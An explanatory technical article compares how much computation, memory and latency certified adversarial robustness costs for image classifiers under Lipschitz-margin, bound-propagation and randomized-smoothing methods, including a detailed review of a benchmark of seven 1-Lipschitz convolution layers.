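# The cost of certifying robustness with Lipschitz margins, bound propagation and randomized smoothing

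## What a robustness certificate is and how its cost is counted

A robustness certificate is a proof, computed for one input, that no change to that input up to a stated size will alter a classifier's prediction. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each class, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. Researchers want certificates because an attacker can fool many trained networks with an adversarial perturbation, a change to the pixels that is too small for a person to notice but gives a different class the highest score. Three families of methods produce certificates, and computing one takes from about one to about a hundred thousand times as much computation as an ordinary prediction.

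Failing to find a successful attack on a network does not prove that the network is robust. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a small network that seemed robust on an image of a handwritten eight. A standard attack, run for 200 steps from 10 random starting points, found no perturbation within the allowed size that changed the network's answer, but exhaustive search found one that made the network classify the image as a two. Many published defences also seemed robust until someone wrote a better attack.

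Two definitions of a perturbation's size are in common use. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 can change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, the full range, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. A perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255 can change every pixel by 8 levels. Certified results in different norms are therefore not directly comparable. On an input with 1,000 coordinates, the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation of ℓ∞ size ε can be up to √1000 × ε, or about 31.6ε, so an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius 31.6 times as large to cover every such perturbation.

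The certified radius is the perturbation size, in a stated norm, up to which the certificate holds. It is a lower bound on the distance from the input to the nearest point where the prediction flips. Finding that distance exactly is NP-complete for networks built on the ReLU (the function that replaces negative numbers with zero), so in practice the running time of exact methods can grow exponentially with network size. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), reports that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a constant fraction of the radius that an exact method would certify. Polynomial-time methods therefore underestimate the distance, sometimes by a lot. When one of them fails to certify an input, the input may be fragile, or the method may be too loose to prove that it is robust. A method must be sound, meaning that it never certifies an input that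 is not robust.

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network labels a dog as a cat with a certified radius of 0.5, it will keep that label for every perturbation up to 0.5. In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that certifying correctness would require the true label at prediction time, which a deployed system does not have. Test sets do have labels, so researchers use them to report certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. If a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 600 of those 800 have a certified radius of at least 0.5, its certified accuracy at 0.5 is 60%. Certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy at radius zero and never rises as the radius grows.

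### The three approaches and what their advocates claim

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If a network's constant is small, its class scores change slowly, so the input must move far to erase a large margin (the highest class score minus the runner-up). Dividing the margin by a bound on how fast it can shrink gives a certified radius. To get useful radii, designers build the network from 1-Lipschitz layers, which never increase the distance between two inputs, and train it to produce large margins. Brau and colleagues claim that this approach has "the lowest price currently known", a single forward pass (one ordinary run of the network). *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, a 2024 benchmark by Prach, Brau and colleagues, makes the same claim and argues that randomized smoothing cannot serve real-time applications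 because it needs up to 100,000 evaluations per input. Fabio Brau is an author of both works, so they represent one camp's view.

Bound propagation passes a whole region of inputs through the network, computing guaranteed lower and upper bounds on every layer's output. If the lower bound on the predicted class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, no input in the region changes the prediction. The simplest version keeps one interval per unit. Gowal and colleagues report that it takes about as much computation as two forward passes, but acknowledge that the bounds are often loose on networks not trained for the purpose. Tighter versions use linear functions of the input instead of intervals. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports a certified bound for a network of over 10,000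 neurons in about a minute on one CPU core. By comparison, one exact solver can take several hours on a network of 300 neurons.

Randomized smoothing runs a base classifier, which can be any ordinary network, on many copies of the input with random noise added and returns the majority vote, without examining the network's internals. The more lopsided the vote, the larger the radius within which it cannot flip. The certificate covers the vote, not the base classifier. Because it is based on a sample, it has a failure probability, which is the allowed chance that the certificate is false.

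Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of the input for each randomized smoothing certificate and called the procedure computationally demanding. They argued for the method because it scales, since it assumes nothing about the base classifier and works with networks of any size. In 2019 it was the only certified defence that anyone had shown to be feasible on full-resolution ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Deterministic certificates for ImageNet have since appeared (Brau and colleagues cite work from 2023), but randomized smoothing still works with any network. Predicting without a certificate also takes far less computation, and Cohen and colleagues needed only 0.15 seconds per ImageNet prediction with 100 noisy copies.

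### Counting the work

Compute is usually counted in multiply-accumulate operations, each of which is one multiplication followed by one addition to a running total. Multiplying an m × n matrix by a vector takes mn of them. Published counts for the same computation can differ by about a factor of two, depending on the counting convention. *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* (2021) gives two conventions for the inner product of two lists of n numbers, which takes 2n − 1 operations if multiplications and additions count separately and n if each pair counts as one.

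The running example is a small, fully connected network with 1,000 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,000 units each and 10 classes. Each of the first three weight matrices is 1,000 × 1,000 and requires a million multiply-accumulates; the last is 10 × 1,000 and requires 10,000. A forward pass therefore takes about 3.01 million multiply-accumulates, ignoring the few thousand additions and ReLUs.

The forward-pass equivalent of a certificate is its cost divided by the cost of one ordinary prediction by the same network. On the running example, a certificate that took 30.1 million multiply-accumulates would have a forward-pass equivalent of 10. The ratio doesn't depend on the counting convention, provided the same one is used for both costs. However, it doesn't reflect the size of the network. Ten passes through a small network can easily take less computation than one pass through a large one,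 and in practice the three approaches do not run on the same networks.

The survey by Li and colleagues compares how the number of operations grows for a network of l layers, each w units wide. Lipschitz certificates and interval bounds both take on the order of lw² operations, like a forward pass. Bounds that carry linear functions take on the order of lw³, and smoothing takes S × lw², where S is the number of noisy copies. In the running example, the extra factor of w is about 1,000, and S is typically 100,000. These estimates leave out constant factors, so they can't distinguish a method that needs one pass from one that needs two.

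The counts so far cover only the work per certified input. Training also takes computation, as does the one-off preparation of the weights, which consists of calculations that depend on the network but not on any input. Prach and colleagues separate preparation from per-input work in their benchmark, because after training a user can prepare the weights once and store the result. Several ways of building 1-Lipschitz layers need products of whole matrices, and multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiply-accumulates, or about 332 forward passes of the running example. Spread over a million certified inputs, that is a negligible 0.0003 of a pass each. During training, however, the weights change at every step, so the preparation has to be repeated at every step. The figure of "one forward pass" covers only the work per input, and a team that retrains its model every night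 may care more about training and preparation.

### Memory, latency and throughput

Operation counts predict running time only roughly. *Design Automation for Fast, Lightweight, and Effective Deep Learning Models* (2022), a survey, notes that they leave out how much of the work can run in parallel, the time spent moving data in and out of memory, and the effect of the underlying software library. *The Framework Tax* (2023) adds the overhead of the deep learning framework, which can make operation counts a poor guide to speed for language-processing networks. In the benchmark by Prach and colleagues, one type of layer performs five convolutions during training where a standard layer performs one, but it trained only about three times slower.

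So measured quantities matter too, such as peak memory, the most memory that a computation occupies at any moment. Peak memory is higher in training than in prediction because training has to keep every layer's output for the backward pass, while prediction can discard outputs as it goes. A user can wait for a slow certificate, but a method that needs 90 GB of memory will not run on an 80 GB card.

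Latency is the time between submitting an input and getting the answer. Throughput is the number of inputs processed per second. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) illustrates the difference with a machine that processes a batch of 100 examples in one second. Its throughput is 100 examples per second, but its latency is one second.

GPUs widen this gap because they do thousands of multiplications in parallel. To classify one input with the running example, the GPU has to fetch 3.01 million weights (about 12 MB at four bytes each) but uses each weight only once, which leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle. With a batch of 100 inputs, it can use each fetched weight 100 times. Throughput rises steeply, but no input is classified sooner, because the layers still have to run one after another.

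In randomized smoothing, the noisy copies do not depend on each other, so they fill a GPU's batches very well. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies, or roughly 900 copies per second. That is respectable throughput for the 50-layer base classifier they used, but the certificate is still available only after 110 seconds. Newer GPUs would shorten the wait but would still have to run 100,000 passes.

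### One fixed radius or a returned radius

The approaches also differ in their output. Brau and colleagues use "verification" for methods that take a network, an input and a radius and report either that the prediction is robust at that radius or that the result is unknown, and "certification" for methods that take a network and an input and return a radius. The literature does not use these terms consistently.

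Lipschitz margins and randomized smoothing return a radius directly, while bound propagation gives a yes or an "unknown" at one fixed radius. This is because its bounds at each layer depend on the size of the input region. In the tighter versions, the linear functions that replace each ReLU also depend on it. Zhang and colleagues explain that this leaves no convenient formula to solve for the radius, so they search for it by bisection.

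Suppose the radius lies between 0 and 1. A binary search first tests 0.5, then 0.75 after a yes or 0.25 after an "unknown", and halves the remaining interval with every run. Seven runs narrow it to 1/128, a little under 0.01. Every yes is a valid certificate, so stopping early makes the result less precise but never unsound. At two forward passes per run, the seven runs take the compute of 14 forward passes, and they must happen in sequence because each radius tested depends on the previous result. Testing 127 evenly spaced radii in one batch would give the same precision in a single round, with about 18 times the compute.

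Whether to count the search over radii as part of bound propagation's computation depends on the use. A carmaker that has settled on one tolerance for its camera needs one run per image, as does a researcher who reports certified accuracy at a single radius, which is the usual practice. The full search counts when somebody needs to know how far each individual prediction can be trusted, for instance to send the most fragile ones to a human.

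## The case for Lipschitz margins: one forward pass per certificate

A Lipschitz margin certificate requires the margin, which an ordinary prediction produces, and a bound on how fast the margin can shrink as the input changes. The bound depends on the network, not the input, so the network's owner can compute it once and reuse it for every certificate.

### Deriving the radius

Let F map an input to a list of class scores, with Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm. A perturbation δ then moves the list of scores by a distance of at most L‖δ‖. If the top score falls by a and the runner-up rises by b, the margin between them shrinks by a + b, and a² + b² is at most (L‖δ‖)². Under this limit, a + b is largest when a and b both equal L‖δ‖/√2, so the margin shrinks by at most √2 × L‖δ‖.

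The prediction cannot change while the margin is positive, which gives

certified radius = margin / (√2 × L).

Every other class has a lower score than the runner-up, and its gap to the top class can shrink no faster, so checking the runner-up is enough. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this result for networks with any number of classes in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The factor of √2 is specific to the ℓ2 norm. In Brau and colleagues' general version, the factor for the ℓ∞ norm is 2.

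Suppose a network with L = 1 scores an image 1.30 for cat, 0.95 for dog and 0.20 for fox. The margin is 0.35, so the certified radius is 0.35/1.414, or about 0.247. Researchers often test at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that size can change one value by 36 brightness levels, or 1,296 of the 3,072 values by one level each. The cat image passes because, in the worst case, the cat score falls to 1.20 and the dog score rises to 1.05. A second image with top scores of 0.90 and 0.75 has a certified radius of 0.106 and fails, although it may still be robust at the test radius.

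An ordinary prediction on the running example takes 3.01 million multiply-accumulates, plus nine comparisons to find the highest of ten scores. The certificate adds eight comparisons to find the runner-up, one subtraction, and one division by the stored value of √2 × L. These ten operations add about 0.0003% to the work, so the forward-pass equivalent is effectively 1. Peak memory and latency hardly change. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds on one desktop GPU.

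### What the one-pass claim presupposes

The stored L has to be an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. If the constant is 2 and the program uses 1, every reported radius is twice what the proof supports, and some of the certificates may be false. Power iteration, the usual way to compute a layer's norm, can return too small a value if it stops early.

The weights also have to be frozen so that the owner needs to prepare them only once. In a typical 1-Lipschitz layer, this preparation uses a fixed formula to turn freely trained parameters into weights that cannot increase distances. Most such layers then take as little compute to run as ordinary ones, but Brau and colleagues note that one convolution recomputes a truncated series for every input. If a network keeps learning after deployment, the owner has to repeat the preparation after every update.

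Finally, the network needs margins that are large relative to L. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes both L and every margin ten times larger, so no radius changes. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but moving the image by about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

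A small L doesn't guarantee large margins, since a network that gives every input the same scores has L = 0. The training loss therefore has to reward large margins. Tsuzuku and colleagues pick a target radius c and add √2 × c × L to the score of every wrong class during training. With L = 1 and c = 36/255, this adds 0.20 to each wrong class. The cat image still counts as correct, because dog reaches only 1.15. The second image now counts as an error, and training pushes its top two scores apart.

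### Why multiplying layer norms gives tiny radii

The easiest way to bound L for an existing network, without special training, is to go layer by layer. A weight matrix stretches any vector by at most a factor of its spectral norm, and a ReLU never increases a distance, so L is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples", used this bound.

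The product is a valid bound, but it grows exponentially with depth. If each of the running example's four weight matrices has a spectral norm of 2, the bound is 16. With 20 such layers, it would be about a million. Szegedy and colleagues computed the norms for AlexNet, an eight-layer ImageNet network from 2012, and found 2.75 for the first layer and between 3.12 and 11 for the others. Their product is 192.5 after three layers, nearly 16,000 after five and about 793,000 after all eight. With that bound, a margin of 10 gives a certified radius of about 0.000009. Changing one pixel value by one brightness level is a perturbation about 440 times as large.

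Other estimates show the same growth. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives a bound of 2,510, calculated by a different method, for a different trained copy of AlexNet, and 9.67 × 10¹² for the deeper GoogleNet.

The bound is loose because it assumes that each layer stretches most in the same direction as the layer before it. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Ten such pairs in a row have a bound of about a million, while their true constant is still 1.

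Tsuzuku and colleagues tried to measure where the looseness comes from. On a small network with ordinary training, they estimated that the layer-by-layer bound was 39.9 times the network's true Lipschitz constant, though this may be too high because they took the steepest slope they could find as the true constant. Using the local constant around each input would have tightened the bound by only a further factor of 1.13. The median certified radius was 0.012, while their attack needed a median perturbation of 0.97 to change the prediction.

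### Why better estimates bring the cost back

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025, *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*). The best-known approximation is LipSDP, a 2019 method that solves a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix built from the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. The solver searches for the smallest L that satisfies this constraint. One matrix covers all the layers, so the method can detect when one layer undoes another's stretching.

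Its computation grows with the cube of the number of hidden units. The running example has 3,000 of them, and 3,000³ is 27 billion, or roughly 9,000 forward passes, before counting constant factors and the many steps a solver takes. This is manageable for a small network because the computation runs only once per network, and 9,000 passes spread over a million inputs add less than 0.01 of a pass each. But a network with ten times as many units needs a thousand times the computation. On an 18-layer ImageNet network, ul Abdeen and colleagues could not run one exact variant, and an approximate variant called LipDiff needed 116.8 GB of memory and more than eight hours.

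LipDiff's bound for that network was 52,546. At a margin of 10, this certifies a radius of about 0.00013, still 29 times smaller than one brightness level in one pixel value. A better estimate can't help much if the network itself is steep. Ul Abdeen and colleagues propose a method that needs much less computation because it checks the constraint only in randomly chosen directions, but its bound holds only with high probability, so it lacks the certainty that is one of the main attractions of Lipschitz certificates.

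Another approach is to bound the constant only near the input, since a certificate at radius 0.141 doesn't depend on how steep the network is farther away. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, used this approach to get tighter bounds for AlexNet and the larger VGG-16, partly by tracking units whose output is zero. If a unit's output stays at zero throughout the region, it passes on no change, and the calculation can ignore its weights.

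The potential gain is large. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Leino and colleagues report a layer-by-layer bound of more than ten million, while the steepest slopes they could find near the test images averaged 96. But a different set of units is at zero for each input, so the local bound has to be recalculated every time. It also depends on the radius. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) reports experiments in which the local bounds rose with the size of the perturbation and approached the spectral norm when it was large. Finding the largest certifiable radius therefore takes a search, as it does in bound propagation.

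Local bounds also take more memory, since every input in a batch needs its own. Leino and colleagues compared their global bound with BCP, a 2020 method that uses local bounds in both training and certification. On the CIFAR-10 test set, BCP took 5.8 seconds and used 19.1 MB per image, while the global bound took 0.4 seconds and used 1.8 MB per image. BCP is fourteen times slower but still fast enough for many uses, so local bounds would be worth using if they certified many more images.

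Leino and colleagues prove that if local Lipschitz constants certify a finite set of points, there is another classifier that makes the same predictions on those points and that a single global constant can certify. In their construction, the score grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary between the classes, so the function is equally steep everywhere. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a classifier. In their experiments, though, the network with a global bound had a certified accuracy of 58.4% on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, compared with 51.3% for BCP. Part of this gap comes from a better activation function, but their networks still matched or beat BCP with ReLUs.

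### How the field moved from estimating to training

Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that training could penalise large layer norms. In 2017, Parseval networks added a penalty that pushed weight matrices towards orthogonality, the property of leaving lengths unchanged. Brau and colleagues note that the penalty only brings the weights close to orthogonal, so it doesn't enforce a Lipschitz constant of 1.

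In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues trained networks directly for a larger certified radius. On their small network, this reduced the estimated looseness of the layer-by-layer bound from a factor of 39.9 to 1.42 and raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. The new radius is slightly larger than the perturbation the attack typically needed to fool the ordinary network. Results were much weaker on a larger, 16-layer network that reads house numbers, where the median radius was 0.029 and accuracy fell from about 98.3% to 96.4%. Changing some layers and training for a larger radius raised the median above 0.08 but lowered accuracy to 86%.

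The ReLU was part of the trouble. It sets negative numbers to zero, which loses some of the signal, and a network whose layers may not stretch their inputs cannot make up for the loss. In 2019, Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed sorting small groups of numbers instead. Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so it preserves length. Leino and colleagues adopted the simplest version, which sorts pairs, in 2021. They also added a "cannot certify" class, which the network outputs whenever the margin is too small for the chosen radius, and trained the network with a standard classification loss. Their CIFAR-10 network had a bound of 15.8. A search for steep slopes reached 11.0, so the bound was at most about 1.4 times too high. Using 11.0 instead would have raised certified accuracy from 58% to 64%.

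Many groups have since worked on layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction, so that the product of the layer constants is 1 at any depth. By the 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues, researchers had scaled this approach to ImageNet and to networks with more than a billion parameters. The tutorial treats the layer-by-layer product as a rule for designing networks, since it is a poor way to analyse finished ones.

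### Whether the cost has only moved

Certification takes only a single forward pass partly because of extra work done earlier, in training the network and choosing its architecture.

Tsuzuku and colleagues estimate that computing the bound during training takes about as much computation as adding one example to each batch, which is negligible. Total training time can still be much longer. The CIFAR-10 network that Leino and colleagues trained needed only modestly more memory than an ordinary one (3.6 MB per image against 2.5 MB), but each pass through the training data took 6.9 seconds instead of 1.8, and they trained it for 800 passes instead of 115. Training therefore took 92 minutes instead of about three and a half. At the speed at which they certified the test set, they could have computed about 133 million certificates in the extra time. Spread over a million inputs, that is equivalent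 to 133 additional forward passes per input, and over a billion inputs, 0.13.

The one-pass figure is therefore fairer the more inputs the network handles before its owner retrains it. Even at a million inputs, 134 passes per certificate is far below the 100,000 that randomized smoothing uses. Training with local bounds wasn't faster either, as BCP took about 158 minutes on the same data.

Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so steady gains would need exponentially more data. Developers can generate the extra images with another model, but generating them and training on them both take more compute.

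The network may also have to be larger, so each forward pass would take more computation. In *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, Leino (2023) proves that a Lipschitz certificate can be exact for any decision boundary if the designer can freely choose the function that produces that boundary. Networks with ReLUs or sorting restrict this choice because they compute piecewise-linear functions. Suppose the boundary has a right-angled corner at the origin, and the score of a point outside the corner is the larger of its two coordinates. The point (0.8, 0.8) is 1.13 away from the boundary, so it is robust at radius 1. But its score is only 0.8, so the certificate fails. To fix this, the network has to approximate a round curve with many short straight pieces.

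In Leino's two-dimensional example, two hidden units were enough to represent the best boundary, but certifying nearly all the points took 200 hidden units. He warns against extrapolating from this toy problem to real networks, and suggests smooth activation functions as a way around the limitation. The forward-pass equivalent would still be 1 for both networks, although one is a hundred times wider.

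The restrictions on architecture are harder to offset. Attention, the core operation of the transformer networks behind current language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies parts of the input by each other. Researchers have built Lipschitz substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. A team that already has a well-trained ordinary network of any kind can't add a useful Lipschitz certificate to it and has to train a new network instead.

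## What the benchmark of 1-Lipschitz layers found

The layers of a 1-Lipschitz network can be built in several ways. Every construction gives a certificate from one forward pass, but that pass can take anywhere from the same amount of computation as an ordinary network's to about twelve times as much, and the computation needed for training varies even more. Published results are hard to compare because the networks differ in size and training time, so Prach and colleagues tested seven constructions in the same network and trained each for the same number of hours.

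### How the comparison worked

The network has 26 convolutions followed by one fully connected layer. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over the image and computes each output from the patch under the kernel. A layer's channels are the numbers it holds at each position (a colour photograph has three). As an image passes through the network, its resolution halves five times, and the number of channels doubles each time.

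The four network sizes, XS, S, M and L, have about 1.6, 6.3, 25 and 100 million parameters, and the number of channels per layer doubles from each size to the next. The four datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes), Tiny ImageNet (64 × 64 images in 200 classes) and Imagenette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes at 256 × 256). Each network trained for 2, 10 or 24 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, so networks with slower layers completed fewer epochs (passes through the training data).

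Different layers also work best with different learning rates. For each combination of layer, size and dataset, Prach and colleagues drew 16 random settings of the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and trained a model with each for two hours. They used the setting with the highest certified accuracy on held-out images for the longer runs. The search thus took 32 GPU-hours per combination, more than the longest final run. The *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”* lists exceptions for Imagenette, where they drew 12 settings and measured epoch times on a different GPU.

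### How the seven layers limit distances

BCOP builds a k × k kernel from 2k − 1 smaller matrices. An iterative algorithm makes each matrix orthogonal, and BCOP combines them so that the whole convolution is orthogonal.

Cayley and LOT use the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. In this form, a convolution becomes a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency, so the convolution is orthogonal if all of those matrices are. Cayley computes each matrix as (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, which is orthogonal whenever A is skew-symmetric (flipping it across its diagonal reverses every sign). LOT computes V(VᵀV)^(−1/2). If V is a single number, this divides V by its absolute value, leaving 1 or −1. For matrices, LOT approximates the inverse square root with ten steps of Newton's method.

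SOC uses the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix, which is a rotation. It computes the exponential as a series: the input, plus the input convolved once, plus half of the input convolved twice, and so on. Prach and colleagues used five terms in training and 12 at prediction. Because the kernel's norm is at most 1, truncating the series changes the output by at most about 1% of the input's length in training and a few billionths at prediction.

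The other three layers guarantee only that distances never grow. AOL rescales each column of an ordinary weight matrix according to how strongly that column overlaps with all the columns, which brings the spectral norm to 1 or below. CPL computes x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀσ(Wx + b), where σ is usually the ReLU and ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of W. If x is a single number, W = 1 and b = 0, the output is x for negative inputs and −x for positive ones, so the slope is 1 or −1. SLL has the same form as CPL but uses a rescaling like AOL's instead of dividing by the squared norm.

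### Work on the image and work on the weights

Prach and colleagues count the computation per image separately from the computation that prepares the weights. One convolution in the second block of the M network, for example, has 16 × 16 positions, 128 channels and a 3 × 3 kernel. A standard convolution of this size takes 16² × 128² × 3², or 37.7 million, multiply-accumulates per image. Their formulas give the following figures for this layer, in millions of multiply-accumulates, assuming three iterations for BCOP's algorithm and leaving out constant factors and minor terms.

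| Layer | Per image, training | Per image, prediction | On the weights, per training batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.7 | 37.7 | 0 |
| AOL | 37.7 | 37.7 | 170 |
| BCOP | 37.7 | 37.7 | 75 |
| CPL | 75.5 | 75.5 | 38 |
| SLL | 75.5 | 75.5 | 170 |
| SOC | 189 | 453 | negligible |
| Cayley | 4.2 | 4.2 | 537 |
| LOT | 4.2 | 4.2 | 21,475 |

Cayley and LOT do so much work on the weights because they operate on the kernel's Fourier transform. The kernel has only nine weights for each pair of channels, but its transform has 256 values, one per frequency. At each frequency, the values for all pairs of channels form a 128 × 128 matrix that the layer has to make orthogonal. Inverting or multiplying matrices of that size takes about 128³, or 2.1 million, multiply-accumulates, so doing it at all 256 frequencies takes 537 million. LOT needs about four such multiplications in each of its ten Newton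 steps, so its total is about 40 times as high. In general, the work is proportional to the number of image positions times the cube of the number of channels.

Doubling the number of channels multiplies this work by eight, but only quadruples the work of a standard convolution. Doubling the image's height and width quadruples this work. AOL and BCOP also take work proportional to the cube of the number of channels, but they operate directly on the small kernel, so the amount of work doesn't depend on the size of the image.

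The batch size also affects the computation per image, since a layer prepares its weights once per batch. For a batch of 256 images, the convolutions of an AOL layer take 9.7 billion multiply-accumulates, and preparing its weights adds less than 2%. Preparing a LOT layer's weights takes 20 times as much computation as processing all 256 images.

If a program caches (stores) the prepared weights after training, predictions don't require the computation in the last column of the table. Caching matters most when images arrive one at a time. Without it, a Cayley layer of this size would then do about 541 million multiply-accumulates per image instead of 4.2 million. The original Cayley code repeated the preparation at every prediction, and Prach and colleagues had to fix this in their own version.

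Caching can't help SOC in the same way, because SOC applies its series to the image. A program could merge the repeated convolutions into one kernel of about 25 × 25, but applying it would take roughly five times as much computation as applying the small kernels in turn.

A SOC certificate has a forward-pass equivalent of 1, because the network needs the same repeated convolutions to make an ordinary prediction. But the certificate takes about 12 times as much computation as a prediction from a standard network of the same size. That is the relevant figure for someone comparing a certified network with an uncertified one.

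### Training speed, memory and certified accuracy

The table gives the number of epochs each layer completed in two hours on CIFAR-10, and its best certified accuracy at radius 36/255 after 24 hours.

| Layer | XS | S | M | L | Best certified accuracy (size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 837 | 763 | 367 | 83 | 61.5% (L) |
| BCOP | 127 | 125 | 94 | 24 | 61.5% (L) |
| Cayley | 356 | 214 | 70 | 17 | 61.1% (S) |
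| CPL | 836 | 797 | 522 | 194 | 65.2% (L) |
| LOT | 222 | 68 | 11 | did not fit | 64.6% (S) |
| SLL | 735 | 703 | 353 | 79 | 62.8% (M) |
| SOC | 371 | 336 | 201 | 77 | 66.3% (M) |

An epoch took under nine seconds for the smallest AOL network and about 11 minutes for the M network with LOT layers. Operation counts predict these times poorly. In the M network, LOT needs less than ten times as many operations as AOL by the formulas, but its epochs took 33 times as long. Cayley needs less computation than a standard convolution by operation count, even in training, but it was among the slowest layers.

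BCOP was also far slower than expected from its operation count. Its speed hardly changed between XS and S, although the number of parameters quadrupled. This suggests that BCOP spends most of its time on many small sequential steps that leave the GPU partly idle. CPL's L network does 64 times as many multiplications as its XS network, but an epoch took only 4.3 times as long, because the larger matrices make better use of the GPU.

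LOT also needs the most memory in training. To compute gradients, the GPU has to keep the results of all ten Newton steps for every frequency. By Prach and colleagues' formula, this takes about 2.7 GB for each 3 × 3 convolution in the L network, or about 54 GB for all 20, before counting the other layers, the images' intermediate results and the optimizer. LOT-L did not fit on the 80 GB card. Smaller batches would not have solved this, because the Newton steps are computed from the weights and their memory use doesn't depend on batch size. With two Newton steps instead of ten, the network fit, but according to the technical appendix, its accuracy was too low to compare with the others.

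During prediction, most of the layers use about as much memory as a standard convolution. Cayley and LOT use more because they cache the kernel in its Fourier form. For the example layer, Cayley's cached weights take up 14 times as much space as the ordinary kernel, and LOT's take up 28 times as much.

AOL and BCOP matched a standard convolution in measured prediction speed. CPL, SLL and SOC were slower because they use additional convolutions. Cayley was about as fast as CPL, and about twice as fast as LOT because it uses a version of the Fourier transform that needs less computation. Cayley has a low operation count but wasn't faster than a standard convolution, partly because PyTorch has a method optimised for small kernels.

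Layers that trained slowly could still reach higher certified accuracy than faster ones. LOT-S completed about a tenth as many epochs as AOL-S but reached 64.6% after 24 hours, compared with 60.8% for AOL-S. The M networks usually did best, because the L networks had not trained for enough epochs. SOC-L reached 46.2% after two hours of training and 65.4% after 24.

On CIFAR-100, SOC-M again came first, with 34.9%, ahead of CPL-M with 33.2%. On Tiny ImageNet, LOT-S led with 21.9%, followed by SOC-M with 21.2%. On Imagenette, CPL-M led with 82.4%, while the best SOC network reached 78.4%. SOC convolves the whole image repeatedly, so large images slow it down, whereas preparing an AOL, BCOP or CPL kernel becomes a smaller part of the total computation as images grow. A perturbation of size 36/255 can change at most 1,296 of the 196,608 values in an Imagenette image by one brightness level each,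 so the high percentages on this dataset do not mean that its networks are more robust.

Prach and colleagues suggest that a layer does well if it can easily pass its input through unchanged. CPL, SLL and SOC can do this by design, and AOL and LOT start training close to doing so. BCOP and Cayley do neither, and they had lower certified accuracy on most of the datasets. The paper proposes that the pair-sorting activation brings different images' outputs closer together when it alternates with layers that change their input substantially, which reduces the margins. The layers' ranking fits this explanation only roughly, since LOT beat SLL on CIFAR-10. The explanation remains a hypothesis because the benchmark compared only seven layers, which differ in many ways.

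### The recommendations and their limits

Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall, which combined high certified accuracy with fast training and modest memory use. They suggest SOC for teams with plenty of computing power and no tight time limits, and AOL or BCOP where prediction speed is crucial. For larger images, they also recommend CPL.

The advice about prediction speed holds for networks of equal size, but a designer can also choose a smaller network. On CIFAR-10, CPL-XS reached 62.5%, while AOL-L and BCOP-L reached 61.5%. Even with two convolutions per layer, CPL-XS needs only about 1/32 as many multiplications as AOL-L. AOL could still be the better choice for latency, because CPL's two convolutions have to run one after the other and small networks leave much of a GPU idle. But where total computation is the limit, as it may be on a battery-powered device, a small CPL network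 looks better than a large AOL network.

SOC leads CPL on CIFAR-10 by only 1.1 percentage points. With 10,000 test images, each result has a sampling error of about half a point, and the random search adds more uncertainty. On Imagenette, BCOP-L scored 9.8%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The search had picked a learning rate of 0.07 for it, while the smaller BCOP networks used 0.002 or less, so the low score probably reflects an unlucky search more than the layer itself. CPL-S also failed on CIFAR-100 in the longer runs because of numerical errors.

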